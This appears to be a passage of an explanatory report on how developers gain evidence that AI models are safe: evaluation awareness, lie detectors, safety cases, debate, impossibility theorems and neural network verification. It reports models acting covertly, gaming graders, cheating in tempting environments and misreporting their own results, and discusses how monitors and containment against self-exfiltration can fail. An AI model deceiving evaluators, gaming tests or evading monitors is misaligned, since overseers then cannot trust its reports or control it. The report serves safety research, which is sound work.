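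As a rough calculation, suppose o3 recognised none of the tests before training, never acted covertly when it recognised one, and was otherwise as deceptive as before. For awareness alone to explain the drop from 13% to 0.4%, o3 would have to recognise about 97% of the tests after training. That seems a lot for a 2025 model, so the training probably did reduce deception. But a model's written reasoning can't confirm this, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Anthropic's audit.

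Evaluation awareness can also increase without anti-deception training. Apollo examined versions of o3 from a period of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Zhong Junbo's *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that during this period, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it seemed to be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

### What does the model think the test is for?

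A model that notices a test still has to guess what the tester wants. In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI published a way to measure how much such guesses matter. TMTPost's report *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026) describes how the two organizations trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty, but that the automated grader that scores answers in training rewarded finishing the task. The other copy learned the reverse.

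Both copies then had to promise not to do something that the task required. A late training version of o3 broke the promise in 87% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It was therefore following the grader rather than the leaders. This version had not been through safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI sold. But they show how a model could get a perfect score on an honesty test just by working out that the test was about honesty.

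A model that guesses wrongly what a test measures can look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six models in the study behaved less safely in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. For example, a model that believes a test measures persistence has a reason to push past a warning.

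Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective substantially improved its results, and telling it an incorrect one made them substantially worse. OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use. This only works for behaviour common enough to observe in real use, so it can't reveal much about rare attempts at sabotage.

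One informal experiment seems to contradict this finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The line may have reduced cheating because it also hinted at the test's objective, which would fit what Hsu and Arnesen found. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

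In the same experiment, peralice at first thought the automated grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. But the model had misreported numbers in its own code. A clean record is even weaker evidence if a model can fool the grader or the person checking the grader's work.

Newer models are getting better at recognising tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI now supplements fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with AI agents that look for misbehaviour. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp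 performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the specific test it was taking, a published test of web research, and decrypted the answers.

### Could a lie detector help?

Developers would depend less on realistic tests if they could find out what a model believes. They could ask it whether it had tried to deceive them and check whether it believed its own answer. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors for this purpose. One was a model that read the chain of thought of the model being questioned. The other three used the questioned model's internal activity or the probabilities it gave to words.

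All four detectors worked better on more capable models when researchers had simply instructed the models to lie. But Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and checked those beliefs by reading the models' reasoning. Three of the detectors did much worse on these models. The fourth, which reads the chain of thought, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5). It had an advantage because the researchers had selected beliefs that appeared in the written reasoning.

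An accuracy of 0.82 is too low for finding rare lies. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 82% of lies and 82% of honest statements, and that 10 of a model's 10,000 statements are lies. It would catch about 8 of the lies and wrongly flag about 1,800 honest statements, so fewer than 1 in 200 flagged statements would be lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

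### How a safety case works

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, a developer can combine several in a safety case. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries such as car-making and healthcare later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases.

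A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting and breaks it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Every step needs an argument that the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. The case must also address "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. The table shows part of an invented case for a coding agent.

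| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The agent will not copy itself out of the company's systems during the next three months |
| First supporting claim | It can't break out of the closed environment in which it works |
| Evidence | Skilled attackers tried for a month and failed |
| Second supporting claim | A monitor would stop an attempt in time |
| Evidence | The monitor caught 990 of 1,000 staged attempts |
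| Argument | The agent has no other way out, so it would have to defeat both safeguards |
| Defeater to rule out | The agent is better at breaking out or evading monitors than it appeared in tests |

Writing down the safety case makes it easier to see where tests matter and what would invalidate them. For example, an agent's awareness that it is being tested might invalidate a test of how often it tries to escape without affecting the attackers' results.

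In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed four broad arguments for AI safety cases. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument gets harder to make as models become more capable.

The second depends largely on monitoring, which is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased frontier models, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A safety case based on monitoring could therefore be sound for one model and fail for its successor.

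Confidence in an argument also falls quickly as the argument gets longer. If a conclusion needs ten claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95¹⁰) if the errors are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not. A developer could ensure that this chance is at least 99% by making each claim 99.9% certain, but researchers cannot now establish claims about a model's motives with anything near that certainty.

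### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In its guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI models are difficult to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

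Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes what the documentation should cover:

- **Alignment training:** Staff and AI agents review the training data and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They also track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Containment:** Several layers of security surround the environments in which models work, and the company keeps records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter.
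- **Monitoring:** Monitors should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, training stops automatically.

A member of another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team has to reply. The senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should pause all affected training.

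The automatic stop is the most promising part because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a warning. OpenAI failed to notice one before the Hugging Face attack. The vetoes are weaker protection, since everyone who holds one works for OpenAI and has a stake in its progress. Auditors should get enough access to check the case, but in Bu's account they have no veto. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

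### Debate as a source of assurance

If monitoring becomes less reliable, a developer may have to show that the model itself is trustworthy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer might do this for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It addresses the risk that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

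Debate is meant to help people judge an agent that is better at research than they are, by having a second AI system of similar ability look for flaws in its work. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so that training both systems to win will make them honest. The sketch relies on four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
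3. The agent will not become much less honest while the company is using it.
4. The agent's work can tolerate some errors.

Each claim needs assumptions that nobody has yet established. The first fails if the agent manipulates its own training. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries, so a dishonest agent could stay dishonest by never trying the honest strategy. The second requires that human judges are right often enough about the simple questions that decide a debate, and that the honest side can win. The third requires the company to keep training the agent during use, fast enough to correct its behavior on new kinds of work.

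The fourth excludes any task in which a single wrong answer could be disastrous. An error rate of 1% may be harmless if the errors are random, but a dishonest agent could save them for the experiments that matter most. Debate would therefore suit work in which sabotage takes many wrong answers, which gives people time to notice.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concludes that its overall argument "is not strong with current techniques". So far, researchers have used the sketch mainly to identify problems to work on, and it helped set the institute's research agenda.

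### What the debate theorem adds

One of those problems is that the honest side may lose even though it is right. In the usual form of debate, system A answers a hard question by breaking its argument into smaller claims. Its opponent, B, picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge. A dishonest A can produce an argument with 100 parts, exactly one of which is false, without either system being able to work out which one. B then has to guess and picks the false part only 1% of the time, so A wins 99% of such debates with a bad argument.

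*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that B estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the error, and A has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. In the example, B can give every part a probability of 99%. To show that an estimate is wrong, A would have to tell the false part from the true ones, which it can't do either. But together the estimates imply that the argument contains about one error, so a judge shouldn't accept it.

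The theorem states that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. The most important assumption is stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the overall answer much. A chain of 100 steps that must all be true is very unstable. If the steps are independent, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. An argument with several separate lines of support is more likely to be stable.

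This result strengthens the second claim in the sketch by making it more plausible that honesty is a winning strategy. It doesn't show that training will find that strategy, that human judges are reliable or that a model will stay honest after training. It is a theorem about the rules of a game, whereas some other proofs are about particular neural networks.

### What other industries do differently

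*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but neglected much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired. They first identify the hazards, assess how serious each one is and decide how to reduce it. AI safety cases have mostly addressed whether a finished model is safe to release.

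Feakins and colleagues compare AI systems with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout their design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". By the same reasoning, an AI safety case should cover choices such as which dangerous material to remove from the training data, or whether a more capable design is worth having if its reasoning is harder to read. They also find faults in how AI researchers construct arguments. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks is based directly on test evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

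A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the danger. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research similarly worries that having to argue for safety distorts an AI company's thinking, and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks from the start.

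Some newer work comes closer to what they ask for. OpenAI's guidelines apply before and during training. The required dissenting report is a sensible precaution against a safety case that only confirms what the company wants to believe. The debate sketch also bases its argument on how the developer trains the agent, and extends that argument to deployment.

Feakins and colleagues reject the idea that AI is too new for established methods, and they are probably right about identifying hazards and keeping the safety case up to date. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because an engineer can calculate from a wing's shape and materials how much load it will bear, while AI developers can't yet calculate from a model's parameters whether it will deceive them. Even a safety case that covers the whole life of a model therefore has to rely heavily on tests.

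## Do impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee?

A mathematical proof that an AI system is safe would reduce the reliance on tests. A developer needs a proof about only one system, which it can design to make the proof easier. Some critics argue that computer science has shown such a proof to be impossible, but they mostly cite Rice's theorem, which implies only that no program can correctly judge the safety of every other program. Other theorems raise different difficulties: a proof may take far too long to find, training may fail to remove dangerous behaviour, and an AI system may be unable to prove that its successor is trustworthy.

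### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property concerns what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes a file, rather than how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is undecidable if no procedure can finish with the correct answer for every program.

The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose such a procedure, *H*, existed. Someone could then write a program *D* that takes the code of any program and uses *H* to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own code. *D* runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When *D* runs on its own code, it does the opposite of *H*'s answer. *H* is therefore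 wrong about *D*, so no procedure can be right in every case.

Now take the property "never does harm", where harm means some specific action, such as deleting a hospital's records. Suppose that a checker could decide this for every program. To find out whether a program *T* stops on an input *I*, someone could write a new program *Q* with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I* in isolation, so that it can't affect anything outside.
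2. Delete the hospital's records.

*Q* reaches the second step only if *T* stops, so *Q* is harmless exactly when *T* runs forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for *T* and *I* without anyone running *Q*. That is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Every checker fails on some program, but this doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. For example, a program that starts at 0 and keeps adding 2 forever will never print an odd number. The proof takes one line, even though nobody could inspect all of the program's output.

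In a given proof system, some harmless programs can't be proved harmless. One example is a program that searches through every proof in the system and deletes the records if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. The program is harmless if the system is consistent, but Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system able to express basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The system therefore can't prove that this program is harmless, though a developer has no reason to build an AI system like that.

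A checker can also be useful without judging every program correctly. Suppose programs can delete records only by using one command. A checker that approves only programs without that command will never approve one that deletes records. But it will wrongly reject some harmless programs, such as one in which the command comes after an endless loop and so never runs. Rice's theorem makes some mistakes of this kind unavoidable. An AI developer using a cautious checker would therefore have to redesign or abandon some systems that would have been safe.

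### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that nobody could reliably control an AI system far more intelligent than any person. They call a system containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input. Deciding whether it will do harm would then require solving the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such control strategy exists.

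The argument is valid, but it sets a very high standard for control. A strategy that also stopped some harmless runs would not count as containment, although it could keep people just as safe. Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that complete isolation would be safer but would sacrifice the system's benefits. The theorem doesn't show how much usefulness people would have to give up, which is the practical question.

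A system that can run any program still can't do everything. A laptop without a network connection can't send an email, whatever program it runs. Engineers can sometimes prove limits like this about the software and hardware around an AI system without knowing what the system will compute. But such limits wouldn't stop the system from persuading its users to do something harmful.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that predicting harm requires simulating the system. The program that adds 2 is a counterexample, since people can prove what it will never do without running it. They also dismiss formal verification because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would have to deal with the whole world. That difficulty is serious in practice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Their version of Rice's theorem is also too broad, because they leave out the word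 "semantic", which excludes easily decided properties of the code itself, such as its length.

The result matters most for AI agents that write and run their own code. No monitor can correctly predict what every piece of code will do, so a developer has to limit what the code can access or refuse to run code that the monitor can't verify.

### Building from proved parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025). They propose building AI systems from parts already proved aligned, using only operations that preserve alignment.

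They define alignment using a judge function *J*(*i*, *o*), which returns "true" if *o* is an acceptable output for input *i*. One of their designs uses *J* as a filter and replaces any output it rejects with a safe default. As long as the model and *J* both finish running, every output satisfies *J*, however badly the model behaves.

This guarantee is real, but it is only as good as the judge function, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining one is the main difficulty. A function that judges outputs one at a time could miss harm that builds up over several, such as an agent revealing a password letter by letter. Parts that are safe alone can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that reads private files could be connected to one that publishes text.

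Melo and colleagues also want a guarantee that every AI system will stop. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation, so it always finishes. An agent that runs the network repeatedly may never stop, so they suggest adding a counter that eventually forces it into a final state.

They argue that alignment is decidable if a program is guaranteed to stop, but this is true only if the same limit on the number of steps applies to all inputs. For example, a program could receive a number *n*, run *T* for *n* steps, and delete the records if *T* has stopped by then. This program always stops, but it deletes the records for some *n* if and only if *T* eventually stops. Deciding whether it is harmless is therefore still impossible in general. A single limit, such as a million steps for every input, avoids the problem because the program can then read only a limited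 amount of input.

Melo and colleagues accept that stopping doesn't make a system aligned. An agent could do irreversible damage before it reached the limit, or start another program that kept running after the agent stopped.

### From impossible to impractical

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a fixed neural network with inputs of limited size, because someone could in principle test every input. But an input of *L* bits has 2ᴸ possible values. For 100 bits, roughly the size of a 12-letter word, testing a billion inputs a second would take about 40 trillion years.

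A better method uses the network's structure. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that compute max(0, *x*), so they leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Once an engineer knows which ReLUs are producing 0, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic. But with *n* ReLUs, there could be up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Here a solution is an input that makes the network break a rule, and it can be checked by running the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

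The proof turns another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has three alternatives, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The network represents true as 1, false as 0 and "not *c*" as 1 − *c*. For a condition whose alternatives have the values *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, it computes

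*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃)).

For each condition, *y* is 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds the values of *y* for all *m* conditions, so its output can reach *m* only if one choice satisfies all of them. A fast way to check whether the output ever reaches *m* would therefore be a fast way to solve 3-SAT. The full proof adds more ReLUs to handle inputs between 0 and 1.

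NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues themselves proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, partly because their method could ignore many of the ReLUs.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification can remain hard without exact coincidences between a network's parameters, which would be unlikely in practice. The proof constructs networks whose safe and unsafe outputs are so far apart that a small random change to every parameter almost never affects the answer. Even when running time is averaged over these changes, no exact method can be fast for every starting network unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly, which most researchers doubt. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained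 networks are hard to verify.

### A hardness assumption that failed

Some results about verification relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than the difficulty of NP-complete problems. ETH is a 1999 conjecture that solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above 0.

Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every such *c*. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, and the result has a machine-checked proof in Lean. A simpler refutation followed within about a month, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

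The refutation removes the support for a result in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, by Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025). They showed that, if ETH was true, essentially the best possible way to verify a ReLU network was to go through every region of inputs in which the network is linear. With one layer of *n* ReLUs and *d* inputs, there can be roughly *n*ᵈ regions. For 1,000 ReLUs, that is about a billion regions with 3 inputs and 10³⁰ with 10 inputs.

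*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, points out that consequences of ETH can be true even though ETH is false, so the method may still be the best possible. Verification is still NP-complete, because that result never depended on ETH.

The new algorithms don't make verification faster in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version still amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions). No computer could store an input that large.

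It is still unknown whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions, which is the P versus NP question. OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in early October 2026, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that none brought this question closer to an answer. A proof that P and NP differ would rule out a fast method for verifying every network, but developers could still design networks that are easy to verify. If P equals NP, fast verification might become possible, but developers would still need a formal specification of what the network should do.

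### Can training remove a behaviour completely?

Training often makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it, as happened when OpenAI trained o3 not to take covert actions. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, for any behaviour a model has a non-zero probability of showing, there is a prompt that can bring it out. Longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely.

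Roughly, the argument treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training gives the badly behaved part very little weight, but an attacker can increase that weight with a prompt full of text that this part would be more likely to produce than the well-behaved part.

For example, suppose the odds of the bad part being in control start at one in a million and double with each sentence of the prompt. After 20 sentences they have grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, so the two parts are about equally likely to be in control. After 30, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the bad part. If each sentence raised the odds by only 1%, the attacker would need about 1,400 sentences to make them even. The danger therefore depends on how easily a prompt can distinguish the two parts and how long a prompt the developer allows.

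Real models may not behave like such a mixture, although users have found many prompts that get around a model's training. The theorem also doesn't cover safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers however likely the model is to produce them. Attackers may be able to get past the filter too.

The result is about deliberate attacks, so it doesn't predict how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. But agents with trustworthy users can still be attacked, because they also read web pages and emails that strangers wrote.

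### The Löbian obstacle

Another theorem matters for AI systems that build their own successors. LessWrong uses the term *tiling agent* for an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. The original agent needs a reason to trust that the later ones will keep its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* in 2013.

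Suppose an agent acts only after it has proved, in a proof system *S*, that the action is safe. It is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee every action the successor will consider, so it needs a general assurance that whatever *S* proves safe really is safe.

Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving this in *S*. For any statement *A*, if *S* proves "if *S* proves *A*, then *A* is true", then *S* also proves *A*. Suppose the agent could prove in *S* that everything *S* proves is true. Then *S* would prove "if *S* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true", so by the theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and be useless. The agent can therefore get the assurance only for actions it can already prove safe, which defeats the purpose of a successor that can deal with new situations.

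Some kinds of self-improvement avoid this obstacle. For example, an agent can replace one of its sorting routines with a faster one if it proves that both always give the same result. The obstacle arises when the agent has to rely on proofs that a successor hasn't found yet.

One partial solution is for the agent to give its successor a weaker proof system that *S* can prove reliable. But the next successor would need a still weaker system, so an agent that started with ten such levels could have only ten generations of successors. Limits on memory and computing time don't remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also applies to agents with limited resources.

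People could instead choose the proof system *S* and rely on their own confidence in its axioms, as mathematicians do. They would then just need a proof that each successor acts only on proofs a fixed checker has accepted. This is a claim about the successor's code, so it doesn't require *S* to prove its own reliability.

Another way to avoid the obstacle is to use agents that reason with probabilities, since Stuart Armstrong observed that it doesn't apply to them. Such an agent can approve a successor because it expects good results on average, without proving that every decision will be right. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation and sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties from one version to the next.

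This approach does not provide certainty, and small risks can accumulate. If each new version has an independent 0.1% chance of losing the original goals, those goals have about a 37% chance of lasting through 1,000 versions.

Today's frontier models don't choose their actions by formal proof, so the obstacle doesn't directly apply to them. It would matter for a design in which AI systems had to prove that their successors were safe.

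| Result | Main assumptions | What it rules out | What it does not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Programs have unlimited time and memory | A checker that is always right about the behaviour of every program | A proof about a particular program, or a checker that rejects whatever it can't verify |
| Containment theorem (Alfonseca and colleagues) | The AI system can run any program on any input | Control that stops every harmful run and allows every harmless one | Control that also stops some harmless runs |
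| NP-completeness of ReLU verification (Katz and colleagues) | P and NP differ | A fast and exact method for every ReLU network | Fast proofs about particular networks |
| Hardness despite random noise (Soltanalian) | Randomised algorithms can't solve every NP problem quickly | An exact method that is fast on average over the noise, for every starting network | Fast verification of typical trained networks |
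| Enumeration as the best method (Froese and colleagues) | ETH, which is false | Nothing, unless someone finds a proof without ETH | A much faster method |
| Limits of training (Wolf and colleagues) | The model behaves like a mixture of good and bad parts, and prompts can be long enough | Safety against every prompt when training only makes a behaviour rare | Filters and other safeguards outside the model |
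| Löb's theorem | The proof system is consistent and can express statements about its own proofs | A proof within the system that everything it proves is true | Proofs about specific changes, trust based on probability, or people's own confidence in the axioms |

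## What has been proved about neural networks and software so far?

The impossibility theorems do not rule out proofs about particular networks and programs, and researchers have produced many. Automatic tools can prove some properties of image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters. Engineers have proved an operating-system kernel correct, and AI systems now write proofs that would once have taken specialists months or years. But the networks in these proofs are far smaller than frontier models, and the properties proved are much simpler than honesty.

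### A proof small enough to do by hand

This network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

*f* = relu(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − relu(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *f* is never negative. Testing a million pairs of inputs wouldn't be enough, because *f* could be negative for a pair the engineer didn't test.

Interval arithmetic covers every input at once by replacing each number with the range it could fall in:

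- *x*₁ + *x*₂ is between 0 and 2, so the first ReLU's output is too.
- *x*₁ − *x*₂ is between −1 and 1, so the second ReLU's output is between 0 and 1.
- *f* is therefore between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

This is correct but doesn't prove the property. For *f* to be −1, the first ReLU would have to output 0 while the second outputs 1. That can't happen, because the first outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then the second also outputs 0. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule out this combination because it treats the two ReLUs as independent.

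A better method uses straight lines, which keep the connection to the inputs. When *z* is between −1 and 1, relu(*z*) is never above the line (*z* + 1)/2. The first ReLU's input is never negative, so its output is exactly *x*₁ + *x*₂. Therefore

*f* ≥ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 = (*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 1)/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, so *f* is at least −0.5. That is closer, but still not a proof. The engineer can finish by splitting the problem according to the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂:

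- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second ReLU leaves its input unchanged, and *f* = 2*x*₂.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the second ReLU outputs 0, and *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂.

Neither expression can be negative, and there are no other cases.

### How verification tools work

Tools for larger networks use the same two steps. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains how they work in alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading tool. Bound propagation carries straight-line bounds through all the layers, and the tool adjusts the slopes of some lines to make the bounds tighter. If the bounds don't settle the question, branch-and-bound splits a ReLU into its two cases and calculates new bounds for each. It continues until it has proved every case, found an input that breaks the rule or run out of time. A graphics chip can work on thousands of cases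 at once.

Tight bounds matter because they let the tool rule out most combinations of ReLU cases early. Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds as networks get deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it for some intermediate steps, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

Some tools skip the splitting to save time. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), tools for large networks are usually "sound but incomplete", meaning they never prove a false property but may fail to prove a true one.

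### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verification tools every year in the VNN-COMP competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results from July in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earned 10 points for each property it correctly proved or refuted, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows some of its results.

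| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled | Time for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 | Limit of 116 seconds |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Small changes in wording don't change the class | 1,080 of 1,080 | Limit of 20 seconds |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Tiny changes to a picture don't change the class | 160 of 200 | Limit of 100 seconds |
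| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the class | 18 of 18 | 9 seconds to 18 minutes |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to a picture don't change the class | 123 of 200 | Limit of 100 seconds |

Katz and colleagues verified the aircraft networks in 2017, when some proofs took days and others never finished. Three tools can now settle each of these problems in under two minutes.

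A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved every tested property of VGG16, but only 61.5% of those for transformers less than a thousandth of its size. This is partly because the organisers had removed the easiest problems from the transformer test. But the outputs of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models, are also harder to bound, because the attention mechanism multiplies quantities that all depend on the input.

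Another tool, ACT, got credit for all 200 transformer problems, taking about a second on each. But the test contains hardly any properties that are known to be false, so a faulty tool that approved everything would also do well. ACT lost points for ten answers on other tests.

Eight of the 13 tools lost points for at least one wrong or unsupported answer, so a verifier's answers are not always reliable. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks use rounded numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

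The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, lost no points for wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. AI can therefore already help developers build verification tools faster, but nobody has proved Vibecheck correct.

### How far this is from a frontier model

GPT-3, released in 2020, had almost 1,300 times as many parameters as VGG16 and more than 2 million times as many as the transformers in the competition. Faster chips would close only part of that gap, since the number of cases to check can double with each extra ReLU.

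The proofs also cover very few inputs. For the vision transformers, each proof covers one picture and changes to each colour value of at most 1/255 of the full range, which a person would hardly notice. A developer would want a proof about a language model to cover every prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a practical proof has to describe the set of prompts with a rule and reason about that rule, because there are too many prompts to check one by one.

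Of the networks in the main track, the sentence classifiers are the closest to a chatbot. Some of them detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns the sentence into numbers, and a small network classifies them. Each property requires the small network to give the same answer everywhere in a box that contains the numbers for the original sentence and various rewordings. Alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties, so most of the boxes contained points that the networks got wrong. Such a point may not correspond to any real sentence. Even where the property holds, the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

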